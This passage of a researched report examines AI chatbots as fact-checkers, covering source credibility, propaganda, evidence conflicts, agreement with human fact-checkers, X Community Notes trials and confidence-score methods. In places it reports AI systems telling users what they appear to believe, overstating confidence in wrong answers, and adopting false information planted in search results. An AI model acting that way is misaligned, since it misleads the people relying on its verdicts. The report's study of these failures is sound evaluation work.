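Other pages are unreliable or deliberately misleading. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims, using several wordings for each. They then looked up the credibility of every site the assistants had cited:

| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Answers citing a disinformation site |
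|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

Only about 2% of GPT-5's sources had low credibility, but it cited so many that 15% of its answers included a disinformation site. An answer may link to a false story to rebut it rather than endorse it, but a reader who follows the link may still end up on a propaganda site. When GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% when it did not. GPT-4o cited a slightly higher share of low-credibility sources when the user appeared to believe the claim (2.7%) than when the user wanted to check it (1.8%).

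The assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times on the war in Ukraine alone. Roughly three-quarters of these citations led to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. Some such sites imitate established newspapers, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots have confused the imitations with the originals.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots tested in August 2025 repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year the chatbots gained web search but also stopped declining questions, so some of the increase may come from questions they would previously have refused to answer.

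The language of the question affects which pages a search finds. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems behind the answers. A checker that handles posts in several languages should search in more than one, and its operators should measure its accuracy in each.

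### Chatbots, search pages and AI summaries on foreign propaganda

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which describes a test the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. Some questions assumed the false story was true. One of these asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

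NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines:

| What NPR examined | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | About three-quarters debunked the story; 12 (6.7%) failed to challenge it |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) failed |
| AI summaries above the results | 62 | Most debunked the story, but they failed more often than the ordinary links |

The summaries differed greatly between search engines. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half, and most of them failed. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Although language models write both chatbot answers and search summaries, good results from one don't guarantee good results from the other.

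The percentages for chatbots and search pages are hard to compare directly. A search page failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so one good link among several bad ones was enough to pass. A chatbot, by contrast, has to challenge the story in its single answer. Google also complained that the questions were rare and that many of the "failures" had offered useful context.

A bigger limitation for fact-checking is that all 30 stories were false. A chatbot that rejected everything would have had a perfect score, and the test can't show how often these chatbots would reject true stories. A chatbot can also give a correct answer but name the wrong source. Meta AI attributed one false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, when it came from a video impersonating the magazine.

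### When memory and the page disagree

A retrieved page may contradict what the model learned in training. The model should change its verdict if the page is right and keep it if the page is wrong. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models do this.

They first asked each model for its verdict several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if it gave the same answer every time. If the verdict was right, they showed the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had made by altering genuine evidence. If the verdict was wrong, they showed it the genuine evidence. For five of the models, the results on confident verdicts were:

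| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

False evidence led GPT-4o mini to abandon a correct verdict about 60% of the time, while accurate evidence led it to correct a wrong one only about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was easier to correct than to mislead. A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor predictor of how evidence would sway it. Qwen3-32B was right on 87.7% of the claims without evidence and DeepSeek-V3 on 64.2%, but after false evidence contradicted their correct verdicts, both were right on only about 45%.

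Sun and colleagues also gave the models accurate evidence about events that had happened after their training. With this evidence, Llama 3 8B corrected 94.8% of its confident errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was more cautious, corrected only 28.7%. Every claim in this part of the test was true, so a model that accepted whatever it read would have scored well.

These rates don't predict how often a live search would mislead a model. Real searches usually return several pages, some of which may show that another is false, and most of the models tested were small or are now old. Size seems to help. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did far better than the 8-billion one at accepting good evidence and resisting bad evidence.

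As a remedy, Sun and colleagues had each model judge a claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence. Their system keeps the verdict from memory only if it is clearly more stable than the verdict with evidence. Averaged over accurate and false evidence, this method beat the best alternative by 6.6 points on the small model Mistral-7B but by only 0.1 on GPT-4o mini, and it did 4.2 points worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a model can repeat the same mistake five times after reading a convincing false page.

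## Comparing the verdicts with those of human fact-checkers

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from claims that fact-checking organisations selected, but people on X ask about whatever posts they come across. To see how Grok and Perplexity handle those posts, Renault and colleagues compared the two bots' verdicts with each other and with those of professional fact-checkers.

### What people asked, and how often the bots agreed

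Fact-checking requests, mostly about politics, economics and current events, made up 7.6% of all interactions with the Grok and Perplexity bots. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

Both bots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers or crowds of ordinary raters found the same pattern, so it is probably not specific to the bots. But if bots and fact-checkers shared a political bias, comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

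On posts that both bots rated, their verdicts agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false, and the remaining third were milder differences. When both bots gave a definite "true" or "false", they contradicted each other at least a fifth of the time. That minimum assumes every matching verdict was definite (13.6 / (13.6 + 52.6) = 20.5%), and the share would be higher if some were not.

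### Two sets of figures for agreement with fact-checkers

The paper has gone through several versions, and the main result changed between them. Renault and colleagues announced one version in February 2026. Wack and Warren quote a later one in their October 2026 paper:

| | February 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
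| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity's agreement with a fact-checker | 57.7% | – |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The later figures are better to use because they are based on nearly twice as many posts and on ratings by three hired professionals. The agreement rates between the two bots come from the February version.

In February, both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Grok was 9.5 points behind. In the later version, it was only 1.4 points behind, and more than half of that change came from a 4.7-point fall in agreement among the fact-checkers. Swings like this are expected with small samples. If each post counts once, an agreement rate near 58% has a margin of error of about ten points either way with 100 posts, and about seven with 188.

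In the February version, Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers used its API (application programming interface), which lets developers' programs send requests directly to the model. Through the API, its agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from their agreement with each other, but with only 100 posts, the researchers could have missed a real gap of several points. Wack and Warren attribute the later 57.9% to "Grok-3", a label that doesn't specify the access route, so some of the improvement since February could come from a change of route.

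The API may do better partly because a program can request a label from it. The public bot writes a short reply to a person, which a researcher must then label, and this step introduces errors. Wack and Warren's two human coders labelled 16 of 100 replies differently, though only one of those differences was between "true" and "false". Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled the full collection, agreed with each human on 74% of the replies, and nearly all the differences were about whether a reply counted as mixed. Some apparent disagreements between a bot and a fact-checker may therefore result from how the bot's reply was labelled.

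### Why human agreement limits an accuracy score

Scoring a model's accuracy means treating the reference label as correct. If two fact-checkers give a post different labels, either one of them is wrong or the post allows more than one verdict. Either way, the model can't match both labels.

Suppose three fact-checkers label every post, and the model's score is its average agreement with the three. The best possible result on each post depends on how they split:

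| The three labels | Pairs of fact-checkers who agree | Most fact-checkers a model can match |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Two against one | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All different | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

An agreement rate of 59.3% could arise if the fact-checkers were unanimous on 39% of posts and split two to one on the other 61%. A model that always chose the majority label would then score about 80% (39% plus two-thirds of 61%). If some posts drew three different labels, the maximum would be lower, but still at least 73%.

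The highest achievable score is somewhere between 73% and 80%. A typical fact-checker scores 59.3% when measured against the other two, and Grok's 57.9% is roughly the same, with room to improve. A model whose verdicts were always correct might still score below the maximum, because it would lose points whenever the majority of fact-checkers was wrong.

Very different models can also get the same score. Suppose three fact-checkers all agree on 39 of 100 posts and split two to one on the other 61. Model A matches the fact-checkers on all 39 unanimous posts, matches the lone dissenter on 57 of the split posts, and gives a label nobody chose on the last four. Model B matches the majority on every split post but gets only 17 of the unanimous ones right. Both score 58%, but Model B is clearly worse because it fails on the posts where the right answer is least in doubt.

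If independent fact-checkers often disagree about a set of posts, a model that matches one organisation's verdicts 90% of the time has probably found that organisation's articles. Human agreement varies from task to task, and was about 71% on AVeriTeC, where the claims were already worded. Each test therefore needs its own measure of human agreement, using the same posts and labels.

### What readers believe

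Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their response to Grok, but not to Perplexity, depended on their political party.

The experiment measures persuasion, not accuracy. If readers believe a wrong verdict as readily as a right one, a persuasive bot that is often wrong could do considerable harm. The party split means a platform could publish the same correct verdict under two names and persuade different people with each.

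### The field trial of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker collected human judgements by having their own AI system propose Community Notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was worth writing and, if so, wrote it. It skipped 29.0% of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

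The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, but only 814 posts received both kinds. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 Community Notes contributors.

Human notes reached helpful status more often than AI notes (18.0% compared with 13.1%), but the AI notes were at a disadvantage. X makes a post available to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes also collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and X's algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

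Li and Bakker analysed the individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

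A second analysis included only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still had a higher average score on X's helpfulness scale (0.21 against 0.18), but they were not significantly more likely to reach helpful status. When one person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time. Overall, the trial found a real but small preference for the AI notes.

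### Why a helpful note may be wrong

A rater can judge a note's tone at a glance, but judging whether it is true may take research. The reasons that raters gave in Li and Bakker's trial suggest that tone and sources explain much of the AI notes' advantage. X lets raters attach tags to their ratings, and these are the average shares of ratings with each tag on posts that had both kinds of note:

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
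|---|---|---|
| *Among favourable or middling ratings* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among unfavourable or middling ratings* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The "incorrect" tag is the closest to a judgement of accuracy, and the difference between AI and human notes on that tag could be due to chance (p = 0.32). The percentages are shares of the less favourable ratings only, so they don't mean that a quarter of the notes were wrong. Raters may also be mistaken when they call a note incorrect. Raters liked the AI notes slightly better than the human ones, but the trial provides no evidence that the AI notes were more accurate.

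A note can also be accurate but unhelpful. Raters often chose "not needed" when the AI system had taken a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it, even though nobody reading the post would have been misled.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an incorrect note proposed by an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle. The American news channel MSNBC had posted a video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston in October 2025, and the note misdated the video to 2017. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false date in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

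CJR also found AI notes that assumed Donald Trump was no longer president. Raters rejected those too, so the voting does stop some obvious errors. But more than three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025 had no rating result, and subtler mistakes are harder for raters to spot. Measuring accuracy would require a separate fact-check of a random sample of notes, including those that X never displayed.

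Even the comparison between human and AI notes does not fully separate the two, because 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's trial cited Grok as a source. Human notes may also be getting scarcer. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that in the three months after Grok's launch on X, people wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes, though they say they cannot establish from their data that Grok caused it. If Grok did cause it, the growth of AI fact-checking is leaving fewer human judgements to test it against.

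### Asking the same questions every day

The 39 major errors in Full Fact's before-and-after trial came from questions about fake content and false claims already in circulation, so they can't show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

The charity's autumn benchmark is closer to an ordinary user's experience. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

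Staff scored the answers on five criteria. *Factuality* covers accuracy and the correct use of evidence, and *transparency* covers sources and admissions of uncertainty. *Timeliness* means that the information is current. *Consistency* means giving materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the question. *Civic responsibility* includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

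The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented out-of-date policies or figures as current. Several gave a single answer to questions on which England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, so a reader in Scotland might be told the English rule. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

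An answer can change from one day to the next because language models usually choose their words partly at random, the search returns different pages, or the company has updated the model. Sometimes the answer should change because the facts have, so a fair test of consistency has to compare each answer with what was correct on that day.

A chatbot's answer to the same question can change from day to day, so a single test is unreliable. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 50 days out of 70, a test on one random day has a 29% chance of recording it as wrong. Repeating the question shows how often the chatbot gets it right. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions, and one organisation marks them all. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the charity's results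 in full, which will allow others to check the marking.

The same issue arises on X, where several people may ask Grok about one post and get different replies. Mantzarlis's public tracker of the most-questioned posts shows Grok's median reply to each. Wack and Warren used the first true-or-false verdict that Grok gave on a post. When they tried other reasonable rules for choosing a verdict, the share of posts judged true changed by no more than one percentage point. Differences between replies may largely cancel out in a total, but a user who asks once sees only one reply.

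### Designing a fair test

A fair test should use new claims, so that the model can't find the answer in an existing fact-check or in its training data. The evaluators could collect posts as users ask about them and immediately save each verdict, along with the pages the model read. Human fact-checkers would label the posts later, when more evidence was available. They should also record whether the evidence available when the model answered could have settled the claim. Otherwise the evaluation would penalize a model that correctly answered "not enough evidence" before the deciding evidence came out.

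The test also needs plenty of true claims, but fact-checking organisations mostly publish articles about falsehoods. According to figures that Wack and Warren cite, only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those from Snopes, another American fact-checking site, gave a verdict of true or mostly true. The posts that people ask Grok about seem to be true much more often. When Grok gave a true-or-false verdict on them in early 2026, it judged 51.4% to be true, and a check with Perplexity's model produced a similar share.

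A checker's overall accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims in the test set. A checker that correctly labels 95% of false claims but only 70% of true ones would be 92% accurate on a set with 11% true claims, but only 82.5% accurate on a set that was half true. It would also tell users that 30% of the true posts they asked about were false. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy on true and false claims separately, so that readers can work out the overall accuracy for any mix.

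NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, like its later test with NPR, used only false claims. Its questions also differed from ordinary requests. Axios reports that some were neutral, some assumed that the false claim was true, and some tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Perplexity gave false information in 47% of its answers, the second-worst result among the ten chatbots. In Renault and colleagues' February figures, Perplexity's bot on X agreed with fact-checkers slightly more often than Grok did. These results don't contradict each other, because the audit tested resistance to falsehoods under pressure, while Renault and colleagues measured agreement with fact-checkers on posts that users chose.

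At least three people should label each claim independently, without seeing the model's verdict or one another's labels. The evaluators can then report how often the people agreed with one another and how often the model agreed with them, both overall and on the claims they labelled unanimously. The labellers could settle some of the remaining disagreements through discussion, but the published data should keep the original labels, because readers need them to work out the highest agreement the model could be expected to reach.

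The number of claims also affects how precisely a test measures agreement. Near 58% agreement, the margin of error is about three points with 1,000 claims and seven with 188. A two-point difference between models means little on a few hundred claims, unless both models judged the same claims and the evaluators compared their verdicts claim by claim.

A test report should name the exact model version, the date, the prompt, the search setting and the access route. "Grok" could mean the public bot on X or a model that a developer reaches through the API, and Renault and colleagues found that the API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot did. Google's and OpenAI's objections to Full Fact's use of a developer service suggest that their chatbots would agree more often than the versions Full Fact tested. A score from one route may therefore be too high or too low for the other.

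## Getting a confidence score from the model

Comparing verdicts with human labels shows how often a checker is right over many claims. A confidence score has a harder job, because it must estimate whether one particular verdict is right before anyone has checked it. There are four main ways to get one:

| Method | What the score measures | Extra cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a number | What the model writes when asked how sure it is | A few words of output |
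| Read the probabilities of the verdict words | How strongly the model favours one label as it writes the verdict | Almost none, if the provider releases the probabilities |
| Ask the same model several times | How stable the verdict is | One run per repeat |
| Ask different models | Whether the verdict depends on the model | One run per model |

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to add a line to the prompt asking how sure the model is, which works with any chatbot. The prompt has to define what the number measures. A claim with a 5% chance of being true should get the verdict "false" with 95% confidence, so "5%" alone could be read as either the chance that the claim is true or the confidence in the verdict. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, ask for a score from 0 to 1 for how confident the model is that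 a statement is worth checking, but their instructions also rank statements from very highly to barely check-worthy. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model was unsure or that the statement was moderately worth checking.

Stated scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100 on exam questions, maths problems and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. An operator can treat a score of 100 from Gemini as a 79% chance of being right, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score.

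The model generates its confidence score as text, so habits from training can shape the score as much as any estimate of accuracy can. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60 to 100, the scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On unusual scales such as 0 to 73, the models still tended to give round numbers.

The stated confidence can also leave out information that the model has. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models stated at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading such models' internal numbers could tell right answers from wrong ones moderately well, even where the stated scores did hardly better than chance. It also cites research that traced part of the overconfidence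 to specific circuits that raise the stated score on wrong answers.

Larger models give confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. In Dai and Wang's test, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one between 74% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model, while a scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse.

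The wording of the request also affects the score, at least for small models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.13 between scores from two prompt formats. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, found that scores from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed little with the prompt, but the test covered only 100 questions. Operators should still keep the prompt fixed, because a threshold chosen with one wording may not suit another.

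### Reading the probabilities of the verdict words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one. If the provider releases these probabilities, a program can read them at the point where the model writes its verdict, for example 75% for "False" and 25% for "True".

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, sort confidence scores by how they are produced. Some models are built to return a label and a probability instead of text. With an ordinary language model, a program can derive a score from the word probabilities. If the provider withholds those, the model can only state a number, which Do Rosario and Atef refuse to list with the other kinds of score because it doesn't estimate the same thing. OpenAI's developer service rejected their request for word probabilities from GPT-6 Astra. Anyone using a model without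 access to these probabilities has to rely on stated scores or on repeated and parallel runs.

Even a native score can be a poor guide to errors. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the AI company CustomGPT.ai, tested a commercial model called Jev on 495 claims, each paired with a document that might support it. Jev gave a supported claim a higher probability of support than an unsupported one 87% of the time. But its confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one only 72% of the time. Escalation depends on the second figure, which measures discrimination. Jev was also overconfident in rejecting some claims, since 29% of those it gave about a 5% chance of being supported were supported.

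When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability it assigns to its verdict mostly measures whether the verdict matches the reasoning. Once the reasoning has ended with "so the claim is false", the word "False" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

### Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency

Before any search, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* measures how decisive the model's verdict is and how consistent its reasons are, and combines the two into one score, called PCC. The system answers from memory when the verdict is decisive and the reasons are consistent.

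For certainty, the model judges the claim, and a program adds up the probabilities of all the words that mean "true" and all those that mean "false":

certainty = |p_true − p_false|

As an exception, the method sets certainty to 1 if the two most probable words mean the same verdict. This can hide real doubt. For example, with 36% on "True", 34% on "true" and 30% on "False", the ordinary formula gives 0.40, but the exception gives 1.

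For consistency, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. A smaller model trained to spot contradictions compares each explanation in one group with each in the other and estimates the probability that they contradict each other:

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

The idea is that a model with firm knowledge will reject a false assumption. Such a model will answer that Australia's capital is Canberra whether it is asked to explain why Sydney is the capital or why Sydney is not the capital.

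The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

PCC = 2 × certainty × consistency / (certainty + consistency)

Suppose a model saw a few articles about Eastmere's libraries in training. Asked whether the council has closed at least half of them, it puts 60% on "False", 20% on "True", 15% on "false" and 5% on "true". That makes p_false 0.75 and p_true 0.25, so certainty is 0.50. The model then writes two explanations under each assumption, with these probabilities of contradiction:

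| | Assuming false: "Only four of the twelve branches have closed" | Assuming false: "Most branches are still open" |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming true: "Six of the twelve branches have closed" | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Assuming true: "The council closed several branches to save money" | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.40, so consistency is 0.60 and PCC is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10, or about 0.55.

The vague explanation in the bottom row raised the score because it contradicts almost nothing. If both explanations on the "true" side had been that vague, consistency would have been 0.95. According to the paper, hedged explanations should lower consistency, but under its formula they raise it.

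The researchers tested the method with five models on three sets of claims. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, given here in percentage points. These are three of the 15 results:

| Claims | Model | Stated confidence | Consistency alone | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact: scientific claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| HoVER: claims that combine several facts from Wikipedia | GPT-4o mini | 39.4 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
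| FELM-WK: world-knowledge claims written by language models | GPT-4o mini | 34.4 | 22.9 | 24.0 |

PCC had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all 15 cases. Consistency alone had a lower error than PCC in nine cases and certainty alone in one, which contradicts the paper's claim that PCC had the lowest error in nearly every case. Two of the three sets had only about 190 claims, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

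A lower calibration error also doesn't prove that PCC is better at spotting mistakes. The stated scores were much too high, so almost any method that produced lower numbers would have reduced the error. PCC tends to produce lower numbers. In the Eastmere example, the model gave "false" a 75% probability, but certainty was only 0.50. Better evidence is that PCC ranked right verdicts above wrong ones more reliably than stated confidence did, except with GPT-4o on SciFact.

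PCC needs word probabilities, so it can't be used with GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's service, which doesn't provide them. For Gemini, Google's standard service did not provide them either, but its Vertex AI cloud service did. PCC also handles only "true" and "false", with no label for missing evidence.

### Explanations that are consistently wrong

PCC assumes that a model's answer is probably correct if its explanations agree. But a model that had learned only the newspaper's count of four closed libraries might repeat it under either assumption. Its explanations would then be consistent but omit the two branches that had shut for repairs.

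Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a similar check on 15 open models. They asked about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If a model accepts both, a consistency score can detect the mistake. If it accepts only the false one, its answers are consistent, so the score can't reveal the error. When two models accepted the same false statement, both also accepted its true opposite in between 30% and 78% of cases. The check missed the rest.

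### Asking the same model again

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a program can ask for the verdict several times and use the share of runs that return the most common verdict as the score. This method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but the score is coarse. With five runs and two labels, it can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

Repeating a check can show that the model's verdict changes from run to run, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model gives the wrong verdict on a claim 95% of the time, all five of five runs will give that verdict 77% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake "self-consistent" when 15 further runs all repeat it.

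*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent on 62% of the science questions, and its majority answer was wrong for 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. These models date from 2025, and the questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary posts. A smaller check on newer Claude models found similar overconfidence in the most capable one.

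Agreement between runs is especially weak evidence when there are only two labels, as *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows. If a model's wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, neither can exceed half the runs, so a majority answer must be right. With only "true" and "false", every wrong answer falls on the same label, so no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is correct.

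Ding also compared agreement between repeated runs with other scores on 50 of the science questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

An operator using web search must decide whether to repeat only the verdict step or the search as well. Repeating only the verdict step is cheap, but every run reads the same pages. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), 14 models adopted false information planted in their search results 68% of the time on average, so the runs may well share an error. Repeating the search may turn up different pages. Kale puts the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools at about one cent per question, so five complete runs on each of 10,000 posts would cost about $500 in search fees, plus the model charges.

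### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes, and agreement between them is good evidence to the extent that it doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of false claims that both models accept as true:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 3.7%.

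Do Rosario and Atef's results show that Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, 3.1 times as many as unrelated errors would have produced. The models gave the same verdict on 420 claims and were right on 354 of those, or 84%. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 93%. Each model was right on about 79% of all the claims, so their agreement added only about five points. Disagreement was more informative, since Jev was right on only 41 of the 75 claims where the verdicts differed, little better than chance.

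Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read verdicts from the models' internal numbers, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when verdicts were read another way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company added only two percentage points to that rate, and the rate was higher for more accurate models.

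Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared. No measure of agreement can detect a mistake that every model makes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls this limit the "shared-error floor".

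### Whether the evidence was sufficient

All of these scores can be high even when an important page is missing. Suppose the checker has found the newspaper article about four closed libraries but not the council minutes. The model may state 95% confidence, put almost all its probability on "False" and repeat that verdict in every run. A second model that reads the same article will probably agree. The scores would be high because they reflect how clearly the article contradicts the claim.

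Searching can also raise confidence without improving the answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model the same questions with and without a search tool, and looked at those it got wrong every time. On one set of questions, its average confidence in those answers was 88% without search, 90% with search, and 95% after training to use search. On maths problems, a tool that ran code lowered its confidence in wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback, since code gives a definite result while a search returns noisy material that may not settle the question. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text, but only 18.6% with it.

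The evidence from larger models is less clear. In Kale's August 2026 tests, search raised GPT-5's accuracy on 783 factual questions from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its calibration error rose from 10 to 17 points. Some of GPT-5's confidence scores with search must have been too low, so overconfidence, which Kale blames, can't be the whole explanation. A model that was right 90.7% of the time and always gave a confidence score of 100% would have an error of only 9.3 points.

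*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* had GPT-5.4 judge whether the evidence was good enough and allowed it to answer "uncertain". The model did so for 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. A version that searched the web and had to give a verdict on every claim was right on 97.9%, so declining did not improve accuracy. Most of the claims were easy, which left few errors to avoid.

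*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which confidence should change by the same amount as the chance of a right answer when new evidence arrives. A constant score can be well calibrated without meeting this standard. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time with the deciding document and 30% of the time without it, and the two situations are equally common. A constant score of 60% would match the checker's overall accuracy but give no sign that the document was missing.

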